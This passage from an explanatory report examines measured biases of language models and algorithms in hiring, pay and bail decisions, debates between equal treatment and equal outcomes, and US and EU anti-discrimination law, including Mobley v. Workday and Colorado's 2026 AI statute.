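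The training data may explain the difference between groups. In the safety training examples published for the Olmo 3 model family, conversations that argued for disabled people's equal standing were 34% rarer than those about gender and 40% rarer than those about race. This fits the results, but the researchers didn't test whether changing the mix of examples would change the penalty.

### Choosing, rating and setting pay

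Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that the way a model is asked to judge candidates can create or remove most of a gender gap. He gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so differences in quality cancelled out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10, the difference between men and women was negligible, and it was not statistically significant for any single model.

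A forced choice magnifies small preferences. Suppose a recruiter thinks two candidates are equally good and always breaks ties in favour of the woman. There is no gap when the recruiter can interview both, but the woman is chosen every time when there is only one interview. Employers in field experiments can call back both applicants, so comparing a model's forced choices with human callbacks tends to make the model look more biased. Wang and colleagues' comparison has this problem too. But forced choices resemble the end of a hiring process, when several strong finalists compete for one job.

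Stating each candidate's sex as well as their name raised the share of women the models chose in Rozado's experiment to 58.9%. The order of the CVs had a larger effect than either cue, since the models picked whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. Rozado didn't ask recruiters to judge the same pairs, so his experiment doesn't show whether people would have been less biased.

Models that favour women when selecting candidates may still favour men when setting pay. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women lower pay. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries combined. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions.

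*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar pay gap with 2,484 résumés. Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary for male and female versions of every résumé. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Those versions differed in more than names and pronouns. The male version of one résumé described a "technical" professional and "technical lead", while the female version described an "understanding" professional and "people manager". A recruiter might reasonably pay those two people differently whatever their sex. Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models again, in both recruiter roles:

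| Change | Cases in which the estimate clearly rose | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Male name, title and pronouns, same description | 4 of 8 | 1.2% to 2.0% |
| Male-style description, same name, title and pronouns | 8 of 8 | 1.0% to 2.9% |

Much of the original gap would therefore have appeared between two women who described themselves differently. The name and pronouns do have an effect in some models, but it is smaller and less consistent than the first result suggests.

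Neither study had human recruiters estimate salaries for the same résumés. American women working full-time earn about 84 cents for every dollar men earn, but this doesn't show that the models are fairer, because that figure includes differences in occupation and experience, whereas the models estimated salaries for matched candidates. A model asked to estimate a salary may also be predicting what the market would pay rather than recommending what an employer should pay.

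### People and machines on the same cases

Li and colleagues' study of a company's interview decisions comes closer to a fair comparison, because recruiters and models screened the same kind of applicants for the same number of places. The share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the ordinary model's picks was less than half the share among the recruiters' picks. With a version that gave a bonus to unfamiliar applicants, it was more than double the recruiters' share. Whether automation selected a smaller or larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than recruiters did therefore depended on the model's design.

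Bail decisions allow another direct comparison, because an algorithm can use the same records as a judge to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated such an algorithm with data from New York City. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

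Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, reached a less favourable result for the same city. They built an algorithm that didn't use race and set it to release 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. Its recommended release rate was 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again.

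Their measure is close to equalized odds. It combines two gaps in release rates, one among defendants who would commit misconduct if released and one among those who wouldn't:

overall gap = (gap among those who wouldn't × their share) + (gap among those who would × their share)

If 30% of defendants would commit misconduct, and white defendants have a 17-point advantage in release rates within this group and a 4-point advantage among the rest, the overall gap is 17 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.7, or 7.9 points. The first group accounts for 5.1 of those points. In the actual data too, most of the gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct, among whom the algorithm was more likely to release those who were white.

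The researchers couldn't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they compared judges. New York assigns judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The misconduct rate among released defendants changes with the share of defendants a judge releases. The researchers extended that pattern to an imaginary judge who releases everyone to estimate the rate for all defendants.

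The two bail studies can both be right because they measured different things. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the defendants an algorithm would jail with those judges would jail, and they could adjust the algorithm to limit disparities. Arnold and colleagues compared defendants who had the same true outcome. On that measure, a score that predicts well can still produce unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

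Arnold and colleagues' 8-point gap also isn't evidence that the algorithm was worse than the judges. Their companion study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in judges' release decisions to discrimination. The corresponding share for the algorithm was 77%. The shares are similar, but each is a fraction of a different total, so they don't show whether the algorithm or the judges discriminated more.

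In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested a narrower use of automation, in which AI conducted job interviews but human recruiters made every hiring decision. Their field experiment randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by a person, and about half as many reported gender discrimination. Those reports reflect applicants' perceptions, so they can't show whether the gap in offers between men and women changed.

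### Whether models exaggerate their data

A model can amplify a pattern in its training data without anyone intending it. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with photographs labelled by activity and by the sex of the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training pictures, but the trained model identified the cook as a man in 16% of new cooking pictures.

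A model can amplify a bias in its training data because, when it must give one answer and the evidence is unclear, it chooses the likelier one. Suppose 67 of every 100 cooks are women, and the person is clearly visible in 60 of 100 pictures. The model labels about 40 of those 60 people as women. In the other 40 pictures, only the kitchen is clear, so the model labels every person a woman, for a total of about 80 women instead of 67. Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by more than 40% by requiring the overall proportions in the model's answers to stay near those in the training data.

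Claims about image generators often rest on a different comparison, between the generated pictures and the actual workforce. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, compared pictures from Stable Diffusion with the American workforce. Nearly all the software developers in the pictures looked white, although only a little over half of American developers are. Bloomberg also tested Stable Diffusion and found that women made up 3% of the judges in its pictures, compared with 34% of judges in the United States.

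Those audits show that the generated pictures misrepresented the workforce. They can't show that the generator exaggerated an imbalance in its training pictures, which may have been just as unbalanced. They also don't compare the generator with human illustrators or picture editors, so Bloomberg's headline about humans goes further than its evidence.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the proportions of men and women in Stable Diffusion's training pictures with those in the pictures it generated. The generated pictures appeared to amplify the imbalance in many occupations. But captions in the training data often mention a person's sex, especially when it is unusual for the job, whereas the test prompts gave only the occupation. When the researchers compared more similar captions and prompts, much of the amplification disappeared.

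Newer image generators can also depart from their data in the opposite direction. Balestri found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 99% of the time for "a person", which is hard to explain as amplification because searches for "person" tend to return more men. Post-trained models that favour Black candidates in hiring also don't match the pattern that field experiments find among employers. Amplification describes some systems well, but developers' later adjustments can matter more than the original data.

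### The same rejection from many employers

Even an unbiased screen can shut the same applicants out of many jobs if every employer uses it. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of an interview at each of ten companies. If the companies decide independently, the applicant has about an 11% chance of getting no interviews. If all ten use the same screen and it gives the same result each time, that chance is 80%. One supplier can reach a large part of the job market, as Workday does with its screening software, which is now the subject of a discrimination lawsuit.

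In Kline and colleagues' data, discrimination is concentrated in some companies, so a Black applicant can sometimes avoid the worst employers by applying elsewhere. A bias shared by most screening models would leave fewer alternatives, even if it were smaller on average.

In *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona measured how often models reject the same people. They tested raw and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers, all small enough to run on a single high-end chip. Each model compared two candidates for a vacancy, and the researchers varied the race, sex and age of one of them. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

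Post-training raised the exclusion rate, the share of candidates who lose in at least nine of the ten models, from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would be about 1% if every model chose at random, and 50% if all ten always agreed, because every comparison has one loser. The post-trained models were still far from complete agreement, but their choices were much further from independent than before post-training.

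Most of the increase in the models' agreement came from factors other than group bias. Bone and colleagues separated agreement about demographic cues from agreement about everything else, which grew about four times as much. Post-trained models were better at matching candidates' skills and work history to the job, so they more often rejected the same weaker candidates. That is useful to each employer, but it leaves some applicants with fewer chances.

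Group differences also changed. These are the exclusion rates for the best- and worst-treated of the eight combinations of race, sex and age:

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw models | 2.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 points | 2.9 |
| Post-trained models | 12.2% | 21.7% | 9.5 points | 1.8 |

Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made exclusion more unequal. The gap between groups' exclusion rates did grow in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates fell because exclusion rose for everyone.

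Age explained most of the remaining inequality. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. In individual comparisons, the post-trained models' age penalty ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points.

Kline and colleagues found an average penalty of only 0.6 points for applicants over 40, so the models may be more biased on age than large employers are. But Bone and colleagues used forced choices and compared people under 35 with people over 45, which leaves out the ages where a difference would be smallest. Some other research also finds more human discrimination by age, including a review cited by Keita and colleagues that found it at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

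The experiment simplifies the job market by having each candidate face the same rival in front of all ten models, whereas real applicants meet different rivals at different companies. Someone whom nine models rejected in the experiment might still get interviews. But companies that all use one model could agree more often than ten companies using different models.

### What biased advice does to people

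Employers often leave the final decision to a person, which helps only if that person notices bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this at the University of Washington with 528 participants, who chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. Some participants had no advice, and others saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race.

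Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate when they had no advice or neutral advice. Biased advice shifted their choices toward whichever group it favoured. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. Taking an implicit association test beforehand reduced the bias in their choices by 13%.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that biased advice causes biased choices. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in real hiring, because the participants were not professional recruiters choosing their own colleagues, and the severe bias was much larger than the gaps in most audits of hiring models.

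Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that this kind of influence can grow through repeated use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad. They chose "more sad" slightly too often, 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers amplified this bias, choosing "more sad" 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with the algorithm went from choosing "more sad" about 50% of the time to about 61% over the experiment. Interacting with other people produced no similar change.

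The same researchers showed participants pictures that Stable Diffusion had made for "financial manager", most of which were of white men. Afterwards, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager about 38% of the time, up from about 32%. The researchers measured this change soon after participants saw the pictures, so the experiment can't show how long it would last.

Professionals also respond to algorithmic advice, though not always evenly. When some American bail judges began receiving algorithmic recommendations, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Because some judges followed the recommendations more than others, the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew.

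### Verdicts by task and group

The evidence doesn't support one answer for all automated systems. It is strongest for hiring by language models, where the answer differs by group:

| Claim | Task or group | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gaps | Hiring, Black candidates | False for disadvantage: recent models tend to favour Black candidates or show no gap. The preference can be as large as employers' preference for white candidates. |
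| | Hiring, women | Probably true on average, in women's favour, though many individual employers also have gaps. |
| | Hiring, disabled candidates | False for the average model, which still penalises them. |
| | Hiring, older candidates | Possibly true, but no comparison uses the same task. |
| | Pay, women | Unknown. Several models favour men slightly, with no matching human test. |
| | Bail, Black defendants | Depends on the algorithm's design and the measure of fairness. |
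| Amplification | Labelling photographs | True in well-controlled tests. |
| | Generating images | True in some cases, but comparisons with the workforce overstate it. |
| Repetition | Hiring | True that post-trained models reject more of the same people, mainly because they agree about qualifications. Age is the clearest group bias. |
| Influence | Choosing candidates and judging faces | True in experiments. The size of the effect in ordinary workplaces is unknown. |

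## Equal treatment or equal outcomes in decisions about people

A recruiter searches for candidates for a job in which sex is irrelevant, and the software returns 80 men and 20 women. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues at LinkedIn ask whether that list is unfair if only 20% of the people qualified for the job are women.

Equal treatment allows a list with 20 women, as long as the software predicts men's and women's qualifications equally well and ranks everyone by the same standard. Someone who cares about equal outcomes would first ask why so few women qualify. Past barriers may have kept women from gaining the qualifications, or the recruiter's criteria may exclude women who could do the job. Either might justify a list with more than 20 women.

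Suppose 1,000 people are qualified, 800 men and 200 women, all equally good, and the list has 100 places:

| Women on the list | A qualified man's chance of a place | A qualified woman's chance of a place |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 8.75% | 15% |
| 50 | 6.25% | 25% |

If women make up 20% of the qualified candidates, a woman is four times as likely as an equally qualified man to appear on an evenly split list. Software that ignored sex would be very unlikely to produce such a list, so the LinkedIn team concludes that raising women's share of the list above 20% means treating candidates differently because of their sex.

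The conclusion depends on the men and women in the pool being equally good. If the qualified women had higher scores on average, the top 100 could be 30% women without any adjustment. Software can also take sex into account without raising the share of women, as LinkedIn's re-ranking does when it spreads the 20 women evenly through the list.

LinkedIn hopes that the conflict between equal treatment and equal outcomes will ease as it learns more about people it used to overlook. In one of its examples, a member's recommended connections go from 75 men and 25 women to 75 men and 40 women, which raises women's share to 35% without removing any men. Adding people to the list doesn't solve the problem when places are limited, as when a recruiter has only ten interview slots.

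### Whether the records measure merit

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (2016), Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian trace this disagreement to an assumption about data. An employer wants to know who can do the job, but sees only records such as degrees and listed skills. Anyone designing a fair procedure has to assume something about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

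- **"What you see is what you get."** The records reflect people's real abilities closely, so people who look similar on paper are similar.
- **"We're all equal."** The groups have the same abilities overall, so any gap between them in the records comes from faulty measurement or past injustice.

Under the first assumption, treating people with similar records alike is fair, and forcing the groups' selection rates to match would pass over better candidates. Under the second, treating similar records alike repeats the distortion in the decision, and matching the selection rates corrects it.

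The first assumption is plausible if the recruiter needs electricians and the search returns everyone with a licence. A licence that requires a practical exam is good evidence that someone can do the work now. If 20% of licence holders are women, a list with 20% women reflects the people available.

Now suppose the search relies on the skills that people list in their profiles, and capable women list fewer of them. Of 300 people who could do the job, 180 are men and 120 are women, but the search finds 160 of the men and only 40 of the women. The results are again 80% male, although 40% of the capable people are women. LinkedIn's calibration test might not reveal this, because the 80 missing women aren't among the people it compares. Raising women's share of the results to 40% would match their share of the capable people, but it would only move up the 40 women the search had already found.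 Inferring skills from people's work history would be a better remedy, because it could find the other 80.

In a third version, the licence is accurate, but training schools turned women away until recently. This case fits neither assumption neatly. Friedler and colleagues allow for such cases with a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they didn't. That is a moral choice about who should bear the effects of an old injustice. An employer can test whether a licence predicts good work, but data can't show whether it should hire as though the training schools had been open to women.

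### What unequal error rates can prove

Philosophers have also asked whether fairness requires any of the group metrics at all. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it requires almost none of them, using an imaginary case about coins. Everyone has a weighted coin, with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. People go into two rooms, and a program predicts heads for every coin whose label is above 50%. In this small version, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest:

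| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The argument runs as follows:

1. The program is perfectly fair. It has the best possible information about each coin, applies one rule to everybody and ignores which room they are in.
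2. It fails demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity.
3. If fairness required a metric, a perfectly fair program could not fail it.
4. Fairness therefore requires none of those four metrics.

Calibration still holds, because a label of 60% means the same thing in both rooms. The base rates are also equal, so a difference in base rates can't explain the failures.

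Critics can object that rooms aren't like races or sexes, because nobody has suffered for being in room B. But Hedden's supporters can add a history of prejudice against the people in room B to the example, and reading the labels on their coins still doesn't look unfair.

*People Are Not Coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger reply. A coin's label states that particular coin's chance of landing heads, whereas a hiring model scores a person from the records of other people who resemble them. An applicant's score of 60% therefore depends on what the developer chose to collect, and with better data the people who share that score might separate into some at 90% and others at 30%. Fairness might require a metric for this kind of prediction even if it doesn't for the coins. If a developer has gathered detailed data about men and sparse data about women, premise 1 is no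 longer obviously true.

Hellman (2020) defends a comparison of errors in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. The argument has four steps:

1. Calibration and predictive parity concern what to believe about a person, but fairness usually concerns how to treat people.
2. Treating people on the basis of uncertain predictions means balancing false positives against false negatives, according to how bad each kind of error is.
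3. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, the decision-maker may be taking errors against one group less seriously.
4. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness, though it doesn't prove it.

By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman would treat that difference as a reason to investigate.

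In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel had already challenged the kind of inference made in step 3. A group's error rates depend on how risk is spread within the group as well as on the decision-maker's cut-off. The coin program uses the same cut-off in both rooms, yet it makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and equal numbers of each in room B.

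Error rates can also change without anyone being treated differently. Suppose a hiring screen selects 90 of 900 unsuitable women, a false positive rate of 10%. If the company's advertising then attracts another 900 unsuitable women and the screen rejects them all, the rate falls to 5%, even though the original applicants get the same decisions as before.

Hedden's case and Hellman's argument are compatible, because Hellman claims only that unequal errors are evidence of unfairness. Someone applying Hellman's test would suspect the coin program, then find on investigation that it is fair. It is harder to show that a real system is fair, because an investigator would need to know why the groups' scores are spread differently. The people may differ, or the developer may know less about one group.

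Corbett-Davies and Goel also object to relying on calibration alone. If a bank scored applicants only by neighbourhood, its scores might be calibrated for both Black and white applicants, yet it could still refuse well-paid Black applicants because they live in a poor area. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. That would rule out the bank's scheme and permit the coin program. However, their proposal assumes that the label measures the right thing, and the hospital model's label measured cost instead of illness.

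### Correcting past disadvantage

In a separate paper, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argues that employers have reason to care about wrongs they did not commit. If training schools unjustly excluded women, an employer that rejects women for lacking a licence uses the result of that injustice as a reason to disadvantage them again. Hellman thinks this gives the employer a reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. A hospital, for example, needs its wiring done safely, so it might pay to train women rather than hire them without a licence.

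Another, more practical argument is that equal treatment at each step can preserve a gap that began with exclusion, and sometimes widen it. The people an employer hires gain experience, which then counts in their favour in the next model.

A developer who wants a more diverse result is better off pursuing it explicitly than relying on a fairness metric to produce it. In a later version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors found that in university admissions, following popular formal definitions of fairness could produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than one chosen for diversity and preparation.

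Opponents of using group membership argue that it can be unfair to individuals. A man who drops off the recruiter's list didn't close the training schools to women, and the woman who replaces him may never have applied to one. Sex is a rough proxy for disadvantage in this case, and opponents of preferences object to it for the same reason that critics of hiring models object to using postcode as a proxy for race. An employer could ask directly about hardship, but few have reliable records of it.

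Gao and colleagues conclude from their audit that a hiring screener fails the basic requirement of equal treatment if it systematically favours any group. They found preferences for Black and female names among candidates with identical histories, so the preferences weren't correcting for anything in those histories. Someone who supports preferences for disadvantaged people could still object to these, because nobody appears to have chosen them deliberately.

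Refusing to use group membership at all is stricter than equal treatment, and the two can conflict. LinkedIn had to use gender to stop People Also Viewed from underestimating women. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that risk scores like COMPAS overstate women's risk if they ignore sex. In both cases, anyone who opposes all use of sex or gender has to accept less accurate scores for women.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

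American employment law draws on both ideals. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans disparate treatment, treating someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, the Supreme Court has read it as also covering disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

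Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. To see how a claim works, suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer's software passes everyone with a certain certificate, which leaves 80 men and 20 women. The pass rates are 40% and 20%. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and here the women's rate is half the men's. The case then has three steps:

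1. The women must show that a particular practice, the certificate rule, causes the gap.
2. The employer must show that the rule is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the women can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. A practical test might identify equally good workers while passing 80 men and 35 women.

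If the job requires the certificate and nothing else works as well, the employer can keep the rule and the list stays at 80 to 20. The law therefore requires an employer to justify a method that produces unequal outcomes, but not to make the outcomes equal.

The 1991 law also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or setting different cut-offs, by race or sex, which would be a direct way to equalise results. The separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equal opportunity are therefore legally risky in American hiring. It is less clear whether a recruiter's search ranking counts as an employment test.

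The bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

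The Court added that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test. So a developer is probably safer comparing several models before using any of them than overriding a model's decisions after seeing whom it selected. In 2025 the Court also held, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, that members of majority groups face the same standard of proof as anyone else, so a man who loses a job because a model favours women can sue on the same terms as a woman in the opposite position.

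### The federal campaign against disparate impact

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop giving priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), is meant to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It gave agencies 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing court settlements, and directed the Attorney General to consider action against state disparate-impact laws.

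Trump objects mainly that the rules all but force companies to engage in "racial balancing". The order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ "in certain circumstances". This description is hard to reconcile with the three-step test, which lets an employer keep a necessary rule however large the gap in outcomes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, accuses the order of "Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law" in the subtitle of *Trump's Executive Order*.

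The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close every disparate-impact investigation. One involved Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Cross argued that Amazon's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. She sued the EEOC for dropping the case. A judge dismissed her lawsuit that November for lack of standing, without deciding whether the EEOC's policy was lawful, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly.

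In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that employers who fear liability for those effects will make decisions by race to avoid it, as New Haven did. Because the government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so, the office reasons, it may not impose liability for effects alone.

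The second step is the weakest, because an employer worried about a lawsuit can also check that its test predicts good work, or replace it with a better one, and neither requires favouring anyone by race. The example of one fire department can't show how often employers take each route. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that New Haven didn't have strong evidence that it would be liable, but says this only shows how powerful the pressure is.

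Its remedy is to treat disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent. An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Duke Power's intelligence test might well meet this standard, and so might almost any hiring model, because training selects features for their statistical link to the outcome the employer wants.

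The Office of Legal Counsel would also count a neutral decision as intentional discrimination if its purpose was to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, a company that widened its search criteria to find more women might be discriminating against men, even though every candidate faced the same criteria. LinkedIn recommends this kind of change as an alternative to adjusting scores.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't change the statute or end private and state-law claims. On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old. Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stopped checking its hiring software might face no action from the EEOC and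 still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law removes that duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original "was pretty aggressive".

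The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the law.

Under the new law, a company must tell people that it uses automated technology in such a decision. If the result goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide if "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and must not default to the software's answer. The last condition may be hard to meet, because participants in the University of Washington experiment usually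 followed even severely biased advice.

None of this requires a company to measure the gap between groups. An applicant can't tell from an explanation of one decision whether the software rejects women twice as often as men. Colorado's existing laws still govern discrimination. Under the new law, courts can hold both the developer and the company using the software liable under those existing laws, in proportion to their fault. The new law also voids contracts that shift one party's share of the liability to the other.

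The Colorado law's effect on a recruiter's search is uncertain. The law covers software that ranks people in a way that affects who gets a job, but it exempts "search" without defining the word. The state's attorney general can issue rules on what counts as a material influence on a decision, which may settle some cases.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over hiring software depends on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting tools, and all of them rejected him. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so Mobley inferred that software had made them. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

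Workday supplies software and doesn't employ the applicants, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law covered it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that it plausibly did. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), she reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had handed part of their hiring authority to its software. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. The common question is whether the system "has a disparate impact on applicants over forty", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*.

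Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 was narrower than some reports suggested. Workday had asked the court to dismiss claims under California's employment law because many applicants live elsewhere. Lin refused, since the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed Jill Hughes to argue that the software screens people out for signs of illness, such as medical leave.

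Maatman and colleagues report that Lin dismissed a new race claim by another plaintiff, who is Asian American, and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Mobley's own race claim was not affected. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that applicants can't.

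No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false and says that customers control their own hiring. It also says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That defense would be strong against a claim of disparate treatment but weak against one of disparate impact, because software that ignores age can still reject older people through proxies such as graduation dates.

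The plaintiffs need data to prove the gap, and they have had trouble getting it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, which it doesn't legally control, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it gets the same protection. If many do, more companies may test for bias, but the public will learn less about what they find.

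### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates hiring software without requiring proof that it has caused harm. It classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must examine each system's data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people on whom employers will use the system.

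European privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data, such as race, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception when a supplier strictly needs the data to find and correct bias and other data would not be enough. This exception addresses the kind of problem LinkedIn has in the United States, where it knows the race of only a small share of its members, but only if people are willing to provide the information.

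These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2026, as Goodwin notes, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, but such an agreement changes the law only after formal adoption.

The AI Act doesn't name a fairness metric or a maximum gap between groups. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to give suppliers more specific requirements. Regulators presume that a supplier who follows a standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers, but only once the standard is final and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

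The target comes from older EU equality law, which bans both direct and indirect discrimination, much as American law covers disparate treatment and disparate impact. EU law is more explicit than American law about preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically chose women over equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. *Abrahamsson* (2000) ruled out choosing a less qualified candidate because of sex. A European employer can therefore sometimes break a tie in favour of one of the 20 women on the recruiter's list, but it can't set aside half the interviews for women regardless of their qualifications.

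## Accurate or balanced depictions of society

Suppose an image search for "CEO" returns 67 men and 33 women, matching the proportions among American chief executives in 2025. The results don't deny anyone a job, so arguments about equal treatment in hiring don't settle whether they are fair. Someone who values accuracy would leave them alone, but someone who values balance might add women because the results could lead people to think that running a company is men's work. Google employees discussed a very similar case in an internal document that became public in 2019.

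### The 2019 leak

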